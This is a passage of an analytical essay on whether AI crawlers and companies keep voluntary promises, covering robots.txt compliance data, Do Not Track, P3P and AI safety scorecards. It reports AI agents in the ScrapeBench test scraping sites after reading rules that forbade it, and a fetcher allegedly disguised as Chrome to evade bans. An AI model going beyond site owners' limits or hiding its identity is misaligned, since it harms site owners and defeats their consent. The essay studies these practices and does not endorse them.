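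Nine AI crawlers visited the two sites unprompted. Seven obeyed the ban: Amazonbot, Applebot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, OpenAI's search crawler OAI-SearchBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive many AI developers train on. Neither site gave Googlebot special access, so Apple's unusual rule did not apply. Bytespider read robots.txt and fetched pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, and the researchers could not explain why, because nobody had asked ChatGPT to visit.

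They also tested crawlers that act on a user's request. In November 2024 they asked the assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products to open the two sites. Both read robots.txt and stayed out. They then searched the 5,000 most popular apps in ChatGPT's store for ones that could open web pages, and found that these used 23 separate crawlers run by outside developers. Only one of the 23 read the file and obeyed it. Twenty never requested it, one usually did not, and one tried but had a bug.

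For the large companies, the San Diego results are much more favorable than the Duke averages. One reason is that Liu and colleagues looked only at AI crawlers, whereas the Duke averages include headless browsers, link-preview tools and much else. But the San Diego sites held only a few pages of test material with no value as training data, so the test shows that GPTBot and ClaudeBot obey a ban when their operators lose nothing by obeying. Neither experiment used content that an AI company would badly want, such as a newspaper's archive.

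### When a person asks for the page

A training crawler can usually replace a page it skips with a similar one. But when a user asks an assistant to summarize a particular article, the assistant can't substitute another page, and the user may switch to a competitor that can open it. If companies' compliance depends on how much they lose by complying, they should be less willing to obey robots.txt when fetching pages for users than when collecting training data.

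OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at users' request, obeyed the full ban in the Duke experiment and both bans in the San Diego test when the researchers sent it there. On December 9, 2025, OpenAI removed the promise that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt from its documentation, according to PPC Land. The documentation now says that robots.txt rules may not apply because a user started the request. OpenAI still presents robots.txt as the way to keep out GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. It kept its promise for the crawlers that can do without a given page and dropped it for the one that often can't, although its reputation was at stake in both cases.

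Fetchers that act on a user's request may ignore robots.txt partly because their duty to follow it is less clear. A browser also fetches a page because a person asked for it, and nobody expects a browser to read robots.txt first. As Liu and colleagues note, the standard does not clearly cover this use. Perplexity and Google take the same position as OpenAI on these fetchers. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, tells site owners that robots.txt works for training and search crawlers but that most user-triggered fetchers ignore it. The shared opt-out the industry plans for early 2027 covers only training.

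Anthropic, which faces much the same incentive, says that all three of its bots respect robots.txt, including Claude-User, its equivalent of ChatGPT-User. So the incentive alone does not determine a company's policy. The promise may also be easier for Anthropic to keep, because fewer sites disallow Claude-User. Only 9% of European sites in a 2026 report disallow it, compared with 26% in North America, and more sites disallow ChatGPT-User than any other fetcher.

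Those figures come from TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers and sells a system for charging the bots. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* (2026) describes TollBit's results for the first half of 2026. On European sites, about 15% of identified AI page-fetchers reached addresses that robots.txt disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the sites that had named them. TollBit counts every such request as a bypass, regardless of what the operator has promised. OpenAI had already announced that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, so that bot's 2026 figure measures how often OpenAI uses this exception.

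TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that bots bypassed robots.txt in 13.26% of requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3.3% earlier. Digiday reports that the share reached 30% by the fourth quarter, and was as high as 42% for ChatGPT-User. Most of that quarter fell before OpenAI changed its documentation, so the company may have stopped keeping its promise before withdrawing it, although the quarterly figure cannot show when the bypasses happened. The trend is hard to interpret because when more sites disallow a bot, more of its requests count as bypasses even if it behaves as before. The 15% for 2026 counts fetchers on European sites, whereas the earlier figures count requests, so it does not show that compliance has recovered.

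AI agents add another difficulty, because the company that makes the model may not be the one that runs the crawler. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) gave six AI models a tool for fetching web pages and told them to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular sites that prohibit scraping. When the instruction didn't mention rules, five models almost never refrained, and xAI's Grok refrained on 11% of sites. When the instruction included links to robots.txt and the terms of service, four of the models read robots.txt nearly every time but mostly scraped the site anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refrained on 14.2% of sites and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the most compliant, on 41.5%.

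These rates understate obedience to robots.txt. Only 602 of the 1,626 sites prohibited scraping in that file, and the rest did so only in their terms of service. An agent that obeyed every robots.txt file and ignored all the terms would have scored 37%. When agents gave a reason for scraping, they usually said that robots.txt allowed it. Even so, GPT-5.2 left only about 231 sites unscraped, so it must have scraped at least 371 of the 602. Some of those files ban only certain AI crawlers by name, however, so an agent that used none of those names could argue that the ban did not apply to it.

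The models complied more often when the instructions were more forceful. When Imperial and colleagues pasted in the full text of the rules and warned that breaking them could be illegal, Claude refrained on 85.9% of sites and Google's Gemini on 85.7%. The models could follow the rules reasonably well, but mostly did so only when the user, who wants the page, insisted.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity

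All of these measurements depend on knowing who is visiting. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, accused Perplexity of hiding its identity to get around bans. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine listed, closed them to all bots in robots.txt and asked Perplexity's service about them. Perplexity answered with details from the pages. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests came from a program that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

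Perplexity responded that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, an outside company that runs browsers in the cloud, and that it used BrowserBase's service only occasionally. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling, so the rules for crawlers should not apply.

The first answer disputes facts that outsiders cannot easily check without records from Perplexity or BrowserBase. The second would excuse the visits even if Cloudflare was right about who made them, but it does not explain why a fetcher acting openly for a user would need to look like someone's browser. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it is not a neutral party. But nobody else had a reason to visit the new domains in its test, so it could connect a question to the request that followed, which a newspaper with millions of readers could not have done from its ordinary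 logs.

It is unclear whether Perplexity had promised to respect robots.txt, because two papers from 2025 disagree. Kim and colleagues list PerplexityBot as making no such promise, while Liu and colleagues record that Perplexity's documentation claimed it would comply.

### Promises and conduct

The Duke data allow a rough test of whether a public promise to obey robots.txt predicts compliance. Kim and colleagues list 28 bots with their scores and their operators' promises. Eleven of the 18 bots whose operators made a promise scored above 0.9 under the full ban. None of the ten without a known promise scored above 0.375.

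Five of the seven apparent failures have an innocent or partly innocent explanation. Applebot followed Apple's published rule. Yandex, the Russian search engine, scored 0.363, but its main crawler was among the eight exempt bots, so the score may include visits that the file allowed. Iframely, MicrosoftPreview and SkypeUriPreview build previews of links that people share, so it is again unclear whether the duty to obey robots.txt covers a fetch that a person triggered. The other two, BrightEdge and DataForSEOBot, collect data for search marketing. They scored 0.000 and 0.024, and BrightEdge's crawler did not fetch robots.txt in any of the tests.

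In 2025, a promise from a well-known company was good evidence that its training crawler would stay out of a site that disallowed it. This does not prove that promising made companies behave better, because a company that already intends to obey, or expects to lose little by obeying, has good reason to promise. OpenAI withdrew its promise for ChatGPT-User once that crawler had become central to its product.

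Named companies that made no promise behaved less consistently. ByteDance's Bytespider ignored the ban in both experiments. Meta's link fetcher, facebookexternalhit, scored 0.375 at Duke, but forbidden pages made up a significantly smaller share of its fetches than under the baseline file. Liu and colleagues found no promise from Meta about Meta-ExternalAgent either, but that crawler obeyed the ban in their experiment. A company may comply to protect its reputation even if it never promised to.

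Bots with no identifiable operator hardly complied. The Duke list includes five generic tools that anyone can use to fetch pages, such as HeadlessChrome, and none scored above 0.012 for compliance under the full ban. A site owner who finds one of these tools in the logs can see the breach but has nobody to complain to. Bots with recognized names made 42% of the visits in the Duke logs. The rest came from human readers and from bots that did not identify themselves, and a compliance ratio cannot be used to distinguish between them.

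## Do Not Track and the problem of an undefined duty

People who sent the Do Not Track header never had evidence of a breach as clear as a server log showing that GPTBot requested a page disallowed by robots.txt. Every major browser could send the header by the end of 2012. A group spent more than seven years trying to settle how websites should respond to it, and when the group closed, most websites still did nothing.

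### From an add-on to the White House

In 2009, people who did not want targeted advertising had to opt out of each advertising network separately. The networks recorded each opt-out in a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, so people who cleared their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted their opt-outs. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, recounts in *The History of the Do Not Track Header* (2011) that he first wrote a Firefox add-on to preserve a growing collection of these opt-out cookies. In July 2009, he and a colleague, Sid Stamm, built a prototype that sent every site the same opt-out in the headers of each request.

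The prototype had two headers, one that users could send to refuse advertising based on their browsing and another to refuse tracking. Soghoian kept them separate because many ad networks' opt-outs stopped the targeted ads but not the data collection. Browser makers later adopted a single header, `DNT: 1`, which didn't distinguish between the two requests.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, backed the idea in a staff report in December 2010, and Mozilla and Microsoft added the header to their browsers within months. The FTC could not order websites to obey the header without a new law, but members of Congress introduced bills in 2011 that would have directed the agency to write rules requiring it. In February 2012, as the White House presented its privacy principles, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade groups, promised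 that its members would start honoring the header within about nine months.

### Two documents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, had by then set up a working group of browser makers, advertising companies, privacy groups and academics. The group split its work into two documents, *Tracking Preference Expression*, which covered the signal, and *Tracking Compliance and Scope*, which covered what recipients of the signal had to do.

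The signal caused little trouble. Besides `DNT: 1`, a browser could send `DNT: 0` for a person who accepts tracking, or no header for one who has not chosen. Browsers were sending the basic header before the group first met, but the group took until 2015 to finish the mechanisms for replies and consent. In the final design, a site can reply with a single letter, such as N for "not tracking", T for "tracking" or D for "disregarding". A site follows the protocol correctly even if it answers D to everybody, as long as its privacy policy explains why.

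The duty depended on what "tracking" meant. Suppose someone who has turned on the header reads a health site's page about diabetes, which contains an invisible image from an advertising company. When the browser requests the image, the company receives the header, the page's address and a cookie that identifies the browser. Privacy groups defined tracking as collecting data, so the company should not keep a record connecting that browser to that page. Advertisers defined it as targeting ads, which meant the company could keep the record if it did not use it to choose what ads the person saw later. The DAA's code also allowed the use of data for market research and product development. Either way, the person would see no diabetes ads and could not tell which rule the company was following.

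The FTC sided with the privacy groups on this point. Its final privacy report, in March 2012, called for a system that limited data collection as well as targeted ads. Both sides in the W3C group accepted some exceptions, such as those for billing and fraud detection, but they could not agree on others. In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected an advertising industry proposal that would have left much of the collection in place. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and one of the most active members on the privacy side, resigned that month because he saw no path to agreement. The DAA left in September.

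The members who stayed eventually defined tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across sites run by different parties, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. They published the compliance document as a candidate standard in 2016, more than two years after the main advertising coalition had left. Too few browsers and websites adopted the group's two documents, so the W3C closed the group in January 2019 and published both as notes, which are not standards. Apple removed the setting from Safari within months, explaining that trackers could use it to help recognize a particular browser. Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025 and pointed users to Global Privacy Control.

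### The default of 2012

The signal itself was also ambiguous. On May 31, 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send `DNT: 1` unless the user turned it off. The W3C draft required the header to reflect the user's own choice, and the DAA had made its February promise on the same condition.

Microsoft mentioned the header on a Windows 8 setup screen, among the "express settings" that users could accept with one click. It was debatable whether that click was a choice. Microsoft could also argue that leaving the header off was no more of a choice, since advertisers treated everyone who had never opened the settings menu as willing to be tracked. But a website could not tell whether a user had deliberately turned the header on or had just accepted the express settings, because the header was identical in both cases.

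Roy Fielding, an editor of the signal document and a co-founder of Apache, responded by changing Apache's standard configuration to delete the header when it came from Internet Explorer 10. Apache was then the most widely used web server software, but its developers withdrew the change after protests. On October 9, 2012, the DAA announced that it did not require members to honor signals that browser makers had set and would not penalize members who ignored them. In practice this meant ignoring every Internet Explorer 10 user who sent the header, including those who had read the setup screen and wanted the protection. Microsoft dropped the default in April 2015.

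### Why it failed

Even willing companies hesitated because the header had no agreed meaning. The FTC can act against a company that deceives the public, so promising to honor an undefined header created a risk that a company could avoid by promising nothing. Yahoo stopped honoring the header in 2014, complaining that no single standard had emerged. Twitter followed its own interpretation until 2017.

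The 2016 candidate standard set out the duty at length, but hardly any advertising company adopted it. This suggests that the lack of a definition was not the main obstacle to compliance.

They had an obvious reason not to. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, studied the advertising industry's own opt-out, which people reached through a small icon on ads. Ads shown to people who had opted out earned 52% less than comparable ads, but those people accounted for only 0.23% of American ad impressions, so the opt-out cost the industry about 0.12% of revenue. If they had accounted for a quarter of impressions, the same discount would have cost 13%. The loss might have been smaller, because advertisers could have adjusted their bids once untargeted ads became common. Still, the calculation helps to explain why the industry tolerated an opt-out that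 few people found but fought one that a popular browser switched on for everybody. In the model's terms, Microsoft's default raised T − R.

The advertising industry made its most generous offer when legislation looked likely and left the negotiations when it no longer did. Cost alone does not explain this timing, because advertisers already knew in February 2012 that the header would cost them money. At that point the FTC chairman, Jon Leibowitz, was pressing them to act, Congress had bills before it, and the White House wanted a privacy law. None of the bills passed, including one that Senator Jay Rockefeller reintroduced in early 2013, and Leibowitz left the FTC around the same time. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, dismissed a petition to make websites honor the header.

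It seems that cost made advertisers unwilling, the threat of a law made them negotiate anyway, and the undefined duty let them keep negotiating without changing their conduct until the threat had faded. These three causes overlapped in 2012 and 2013, so nobody can measure how much each contributed. But the 2016 document failed to attract companies, which suggests that a defined duty is necessary for a voluntary rule but far from sufficient. Global Privacy Control, whose duty comes from state law, has had a different history.

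### One line for every training crawler

By 2026, site owners had the same complaint about AI crawlers that Soghoian had about advertising networks, since they had to refuse each company separately and keep the list up to date. On October 30 Kevin Kelley, who leads technical work on standards at Anthropic, submitted a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that published the robots.txt standard. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, uses an ordinary robots.txt group but replaces the name of a crawler with the name of a purpose. The invented site from earlier could write:

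```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /about.html
```

Under the usual matching rules, these lines state a preference against AI training on the whole site except /about.html.

*Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) points out two ways in which the group differs from a normal one. An asterisk group never counts as a training preference, so a site that has disallowed all crawlers for years has still stated no preference about training. The group also does not restrict crawling. A training crawler that respects it may fetch every page, and the company is then supposed to leave those pages out of its training data. Owners who want to stop the fetching still need "Disallow" rules for each crawler.

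This kind of duty is therefore new to robots.txt. Eight days before the announcement, Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Illyes* on a video in which Google explained that robots.txt covers crawling, not how anyone uses the content afterwards.

### What each company has promised

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the day Kelley submitted the draft. Kelley announced Anthropic's support himself, telling the working group's mailing list that the company had begun building it (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). None of the four companies had started honoring the line when its support was announced.

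| Company | Start date | Effect of "Disallow" under the new line | Use of pages in live answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None given; work has begun | An opt-out from training, with no further details yet | Not covered |
| Google | 2027; its crawler documentation says early 2027 | Same as blocking Google-Extended, unless the site has a separate rule for that | Also stops it in Gemini Apps, but not in Google Search |
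| Microsoft | February 1, 2027 | Opts out of training; a page's own setting can override it | Separate setting, which allows it by default |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Opts out of "foundational generative AI training" | Not covered; existing crawler rules remain |

The last column covers grounding, which means supplying a model with web pages while it writes an answer. Google's existing opt-out, Google-Extended, covers both grounding in the Gemini chatbot and the training of Gemini models. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, quotes Google's John Mueller as saying that a site that uses the new line and does not mention Google-Extended will be excluded from both training and grounding. A site that explicitly allows Google-Extended can still appear in Gemini's answers, but as Google describes that control, allowing it also permits training. A site owner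 therefore cannot refuse training at Google and keep grounding.

Microsoft lets a publisher keep its articles out of AI training while Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, goes on citing them, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*. A middle setting allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding service it sells to other businesses. Microsoft is also retiring two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, that sites have used to limit AI use of their pages. Reports disagree on when the tags will stop working, but Schwartz's summary of Microsoft's announcement and Sasson both give March 1, 2027. Once Microsoft finds either of the new settings anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on all the site's other pages, so an owner who converts a few pages early may leave the rest open to AI use.

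OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the plan a "voluntary effort" and promises that existing controls will continue to apply. Sasson notes that OpenAI has not explained which rule applies if a site allows GPTBot but disallows training through the new line. OpenAI has also not defined "foundational". If the word covers only the initial training of a large model, OpenAI could later fine-tune a model on a page its owner had opted out.

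### What counts as training

Kelley borrowed his definition of training from the IETF's AI Preferences working group, which has spent nearly two years on a vocabulary for expressing these preferences. The group's difficulties resemble the W3C's.

The IETF group was due to submit its documents for publication in August 2025. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* records that the deadline moved to August 2026, which has also passed. At a meeting in London in 2025, most of the discussion concerned whether owners should be able to refuse inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers. According to Open Future (2026), the nonprofit whose proposal the vocabulary grew out of, the chairs concluded that the group had enough agreement to go ahead. In October, however, the chairs reported in their slides for the group that its last call, the final check for consensus, had failed, though they thought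 agreement on a training preference was still possible.

The group then tried to define its categories by a system's outputs instead of its inputs, as Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) explains. By March 2026 it had removed many of the disputed terms, and one of the chairs, Mark Nottingham, complained in the IETF minutes that members made progress at special meetings but little between them.

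The current draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, September 2026) defines AI training as using a page or file "to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". This definition excludes models that a company uses only for other tasks, even if they could generate text. In April, Keller and Thomson had defined it as using material to make or refine any model that can generate content. Suppose a search company trains a language model on a newspaper's articles and uses the model only to rank results. That is AI training under the April definition but not under the September one, even though the newspaper's line in robots.txt would be the same.

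The draft has two more categories. "Search" covers applications that mainly select pages and link people to them, and excludes summaries. It takes priority over the other categories, so an owner who allows search but refuses AI training still permits training models that serve only the search engine. "AI use" covers giving a generative model a page that the user has not directly provided. The editors have left open whether a user who supplies only a web address has provided the page, as when someone asks for a summary of an article and ChatGPT-User fetches it.

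The vocabulary is provisional, with a warning at the top that it does not reflect the group's consensus. Keller and Thomson also deliberately leave open the central question of Do Not Track, whether recipients must follow a preference. They write that a recipient "has a choice whether to follow those preferences", and that the document does not cover if, how or when to do so. They define the uses an owner can object to, but leave the duty to respect the objection to companies, contracts and law.

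That may be the only way to finish the document, since some people object to the project itself. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) defends automated access to public information as a central benefit of an open internet in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*. In *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, the newsletter author digitalmedusa worries that an owner who opts out under a broad definition could also block the summaries, translations and assistants that readers depend on. Both concerns favor a narrow category, which Kelley chose.

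### The case for the new line, and the case against

The practical argument for the new line is strong. An owner cannot name a crawler that nobody has announced, and many owners added robots.txt rules after OpenAI published its crawlers' names in August 2023, which shows how much they depended on that information. One group would cover every participating company, including crawlers they launch later. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, adds that many existing crawlers can already read the line because it uses robots.txt's existing grammar. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, expects that support from four such large companies could make the line the usual signal whatever the IETF decides.

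Kelley's proposal also avoids two problems that damaged Do Not Track. No browser maker can switch it on for millions of people, because each owner has to write it. The companies that would have the duty offered it themselves, for one use that they could roughly agree on. They have also promised, under the EU's code of practice for AI models, to follow machine-readable preferences of this sort.

The group agreed more quickly on training than on the uses that now matter more to publishers. Cooper observes that the industry's attention has shifted to inference, and that Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, could have backed a line for "search: yes; AI training: no" using the definition the group had mostly settled. OpenAI made a similar distinction with its crawlers, keeping its promise for training but withdrawing it for fetching pages for users.

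Critics also object that the companies backed a draft before the IETF had reviewed it. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on standards, told Digiday that this was "the antithesis" of the standards process, according to *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Anyone may submit a draft, and Kelley's has no formal standing, according to its IETF page. Springer also dislikes that the design lets companies train on anything whose owner has not objected. Formally, a site without the new line has expressed no preference, and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a company should do then. In practice, the companies will presumably keep training on such pages, much as advertisers kept tracking everyone who had not sent a header.

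Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that sells advertising for independent publishers, called the line "window dressing", though he still thought it worth having. He pointed out that the companies have not promised to stop buying text from outside scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl. This gap is more in the duty than in the signal. Under the September definition, training on a copy is still training, wherever the copy came from. But the owner's preference is in a file on the original site, and Keller and Thomson acknowledge that a recipient will not know about a preference attached by a method it does not use. A company that buys articles in bulk may never open the robots.txt files of the sites they came from, and none of the four has promised to check. Meta, which also trains large models, has not committed to the line.

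Abu-Fadel also reports a figure from ScalePost, a company that measures AI visibility. Over 30 days, the four companies' crawlers made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties, and only 0.15% of those requests were for robots.txt. That low share is weak evidence that the crawlers failed to check the file. It still comes to about 1.5 million reads, or up to 1,000 a day for the average property, and a crawler needs to read the file only about once a day.

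Parts of the duty are still unsettled. On November 6 a member of the working group's mailing list started a discussion about which party a reading of robots.txt binds, and for how long. If a company trains a model in January and the site owner adds the new line in March, the obvious interpretation is that the company may keep using the January model. It is much less clear whether the company may train its next model on the copy it already holds, which would greatly benefit a company with a large archive of web pages.

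A site owner would also struggle to discover a breach. When a company fetches a page under the new line, the request looks the same in the site's logs whether the text goes into a search index or a training set. The company then processes the text on its own machines, where the owner can't see it.

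## Promises that outsiders cannot check

In 2002, the W3C published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard that websites used to make machine-readable promises about privacy practices on their own servers. Computer scientist Lorrie Cranor had served on the steering group for the specification, according to IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010). She told the FTC that the idea was for browsers to read privacy policies for their users and act on them.

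### P3P and its misuse

A site that used P3P had to publish a full policy. With its cookies, it could also send a compact policy, which was a string of short codes such as TEL, for telemarketing by phone, or IND, for data that the site might keep indefinitely. At its default setting, Internet Explorer rejected a third-party cookie (one from a company other than the site the person was visiting) if it came without a compact policy or if the codes showed that the company collected identifying information without offering a choice. A company with such practices could therefore keep its cookie by lying about them in the codes.

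For *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites. Their software checked for invalid codes, missing required codes, and contradictions, such as a policy that disclosed telemarketing but no collection of phone numbers. It found errors in 11,176 policies, or 34%. The rate falls to 24% when counted by domain, because a few large domains hosted many of the faulty sites. Of the 100 most visited sites, 48 had a compact policy, and 21 of those (44%) had errors.

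Amazon's entire compact policy was "AMZN", and Facebook's in 2009 was "HONK", neither of which is a P3P code. Internet Explorer blocked cookies only if it found an objectionable combination of codes, so meaningless policies like these got through, as did about 98% of the faulty policies.

Some of the errors were clearly accidents, such as typing OPT for OTP. Many others came from copying. Microsoft's own support site recommended the policy "CAO PSA OUR" as a fix for a problem with cookies on framed pages, although it lacked required codes. Leon and colleagues found it 2,756 times, about a quarter of all the faulty policies. A blog article from the technology publisher O'Reilly offered a different string that would let a cookie survive any privacy setting. This string appeared 4,360 times and contained no error that the software could detect. The researchers manually checked 30 of the sites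 that used it. Half had no ordinary privacy policy. Ten had a policy that mentioned cookies, but none of those policies matched the site's codes.

Leon and colleagues concluded that most of the errors came from administrators who wanted to avoid cookie blocking and did not consider whether their codes were accurate. That is plausible, but the 34% measures malformed statements, and a site with a typing error may have been honest about its practices. The O'Reilly string shows that a well-formed policy can still be false. Nobody knows what share of the 33,139 sites misrepresented their practices.

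A website could benefit from publishing a false P3P policy, because Internet Explorer gave sites better treatment based on what they declared and could not check what they did. The penalty for a false policy was mostly theoretical. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that consumers could rely on a P3P policy, and the FTC could probably have treated a false one as deception, but by 2010 it had never brought such a case.

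Certification did not help much either. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, had certified 391 sites with compact policies, and 134 of those policies had errors. In a reply quoted in PogoWasRight's *TRUSTe's response to CMU's findings*, TRUSTe said it had opened an investigation. It also said it required certified sites to attest that their P3P statements matched their privacy policies, so this part of the certification relied on the sites' own declarations.

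Secrecy was only part of the problem. A site that sent the invalid code "AMZN" was easier to catch than a crawler using a false name, since anyone could download the site's policy and compare it with the list of valid codes. Leon and colleagues suggest that Internet Explorer could have checked policies this way and rejected faulty ones. Sites would then have had a reason to correct their policies, although some might have switched to errors that were harder to detect.

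### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments also reported on themselves, though not always. Wang and colleagues tried to establish to what extent the public could confirm that the companies had kept their promises.

Wang and colleagues first had to decide what the promises meant. In the commitment on risks to society, for example, companies agree in general terms to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. The researchers split this into four yes-or-no questions. The question about trust and safety teams was still vague, so they added a test, which only Google and Inflection passed. A company had to name such a team, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

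They turned the eight commitments into 30 questions in this way and looked for answers only in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. Two researchers scored every company separately and initially agreed on 76% of the 480 answers. They disagreed on the rest partly because the commitments were so ambiguously worded. The standard they settled on after discussion was often generous. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some exploitation.

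The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen at zero. Those figures include a zero for Palantir, but the detailed results show it with full marks by default because it does not develop frontier models. The average is 23% with that score and 18% if Palantir is excluded, which leaves ten of fifteen companies at zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points.

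A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. Nvidia, for example, sells security services to other companies but does not clearly disclose whether it uses the same practices when training its own models. It may well protect its weights carefully. The companies promised to protect the weights but not to describe how, so they do not breach the commitment by keeping their methods private.

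In the commitment on public reporting, by contrast, the companies promised to publish. All 16 described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. Although the commitment let companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to release, this gap is much better evidence of broken promises than the zeros for security. It also fits the first condition, since a list of a model's dangers is unlikely to attract customers.

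High scores also need careful interpretation. The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies whose models produce no images or audio got full marks automatically. And as with robots.txt, a company may have kept a promise without changing anything it did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they changed because of it.

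### The 2026 scorecard

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades more recent conduct and addresses a harder question, whether a company's practices are good enough. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence until June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then used 37 indicators to grade nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

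| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | No |
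| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | No |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparation for extreme risks, including loss of control over its models. The reviewers found no credible plan for these risks at any company. The three leaders scored above the rest mainly because of their own research and their support for outside researchers.

The five companies that answered the survey also received the five highest grades, though Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only a hundredth of a point. Wang and colleagues similarly gave their six highest scores to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Companies that take more care may have more to report, but companies may also get better grades simply because they disclose more. Neither scorecard can separate these two explanations.

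The reviewers had access to kinds of evidence that Wang and colleagues excluded, including news reports, lawsuits, tests by independent researchers and private policies that companies described in the survey. They could therefore mark a company down for conduct it would never have advertised. However, their method was less reproducible. Wang and colleagues released a justification for every score, whereas the individual experts' grades for the index are confidential. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still keep all its own promises.

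The extra evidence helps less with claims about what happens inside a company. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it could not verify individual claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. It could not assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also struggled to distinguish poor safety practices from poor disclosure, and the White House scores have the same ambiguity.

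The institute wants to create reputational pressure by making safety practices visible and comparable. That can only work on practices that companies let people see, and answering its survey is voluntary. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition in late 2025 but not for this one. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, became less transparent in 2025 after improving the year before.

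### Can a company prove that its weights are safe?

Companies have a good reason not to describe their security in detail, because a thief could use the information, but they can still disclose something. OpenAI has described an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights, without publishing its settings. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company satisfied each of their three security questions, so the others could probably reveal more without helping an attacker.

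Such a disclosure shows at most that a company says a control exists. The experience with P3P is a reason to have an outsider check. A company could show an inspector its security in confidence, and the inspector could publish only the conclusion and the standard used. For example, an inspector could try to reach the model weights from an ordinary employee's account and report only whether the attempt succeeded, which would give a thief little useful information.

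Companies already use similar arrangements to test their models. In its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI says it gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, confidential details of the systems that monitor its models for misuse. The evaluation group METR published findings on an OpenAI model after OpenAI reviewed the text for confidential material. METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

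These arrangements do not make the outsiders fully independent. OpenAI must approve results from before a model's release and has the final say over what appears in its own reports. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers, though it says the payment never depends on their conclusions. The index's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. The auditors that companies must appoint under the 2026 White House Accord will face the same problem. The TRUSTe episode adds a more basic requirement, that the auditor examine the thing itself and not a statement about it.

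An auditor can assess how good the defenses are on the day of an inspection, but cannot prove that nobody has copied the weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

### Reporting channels for staff

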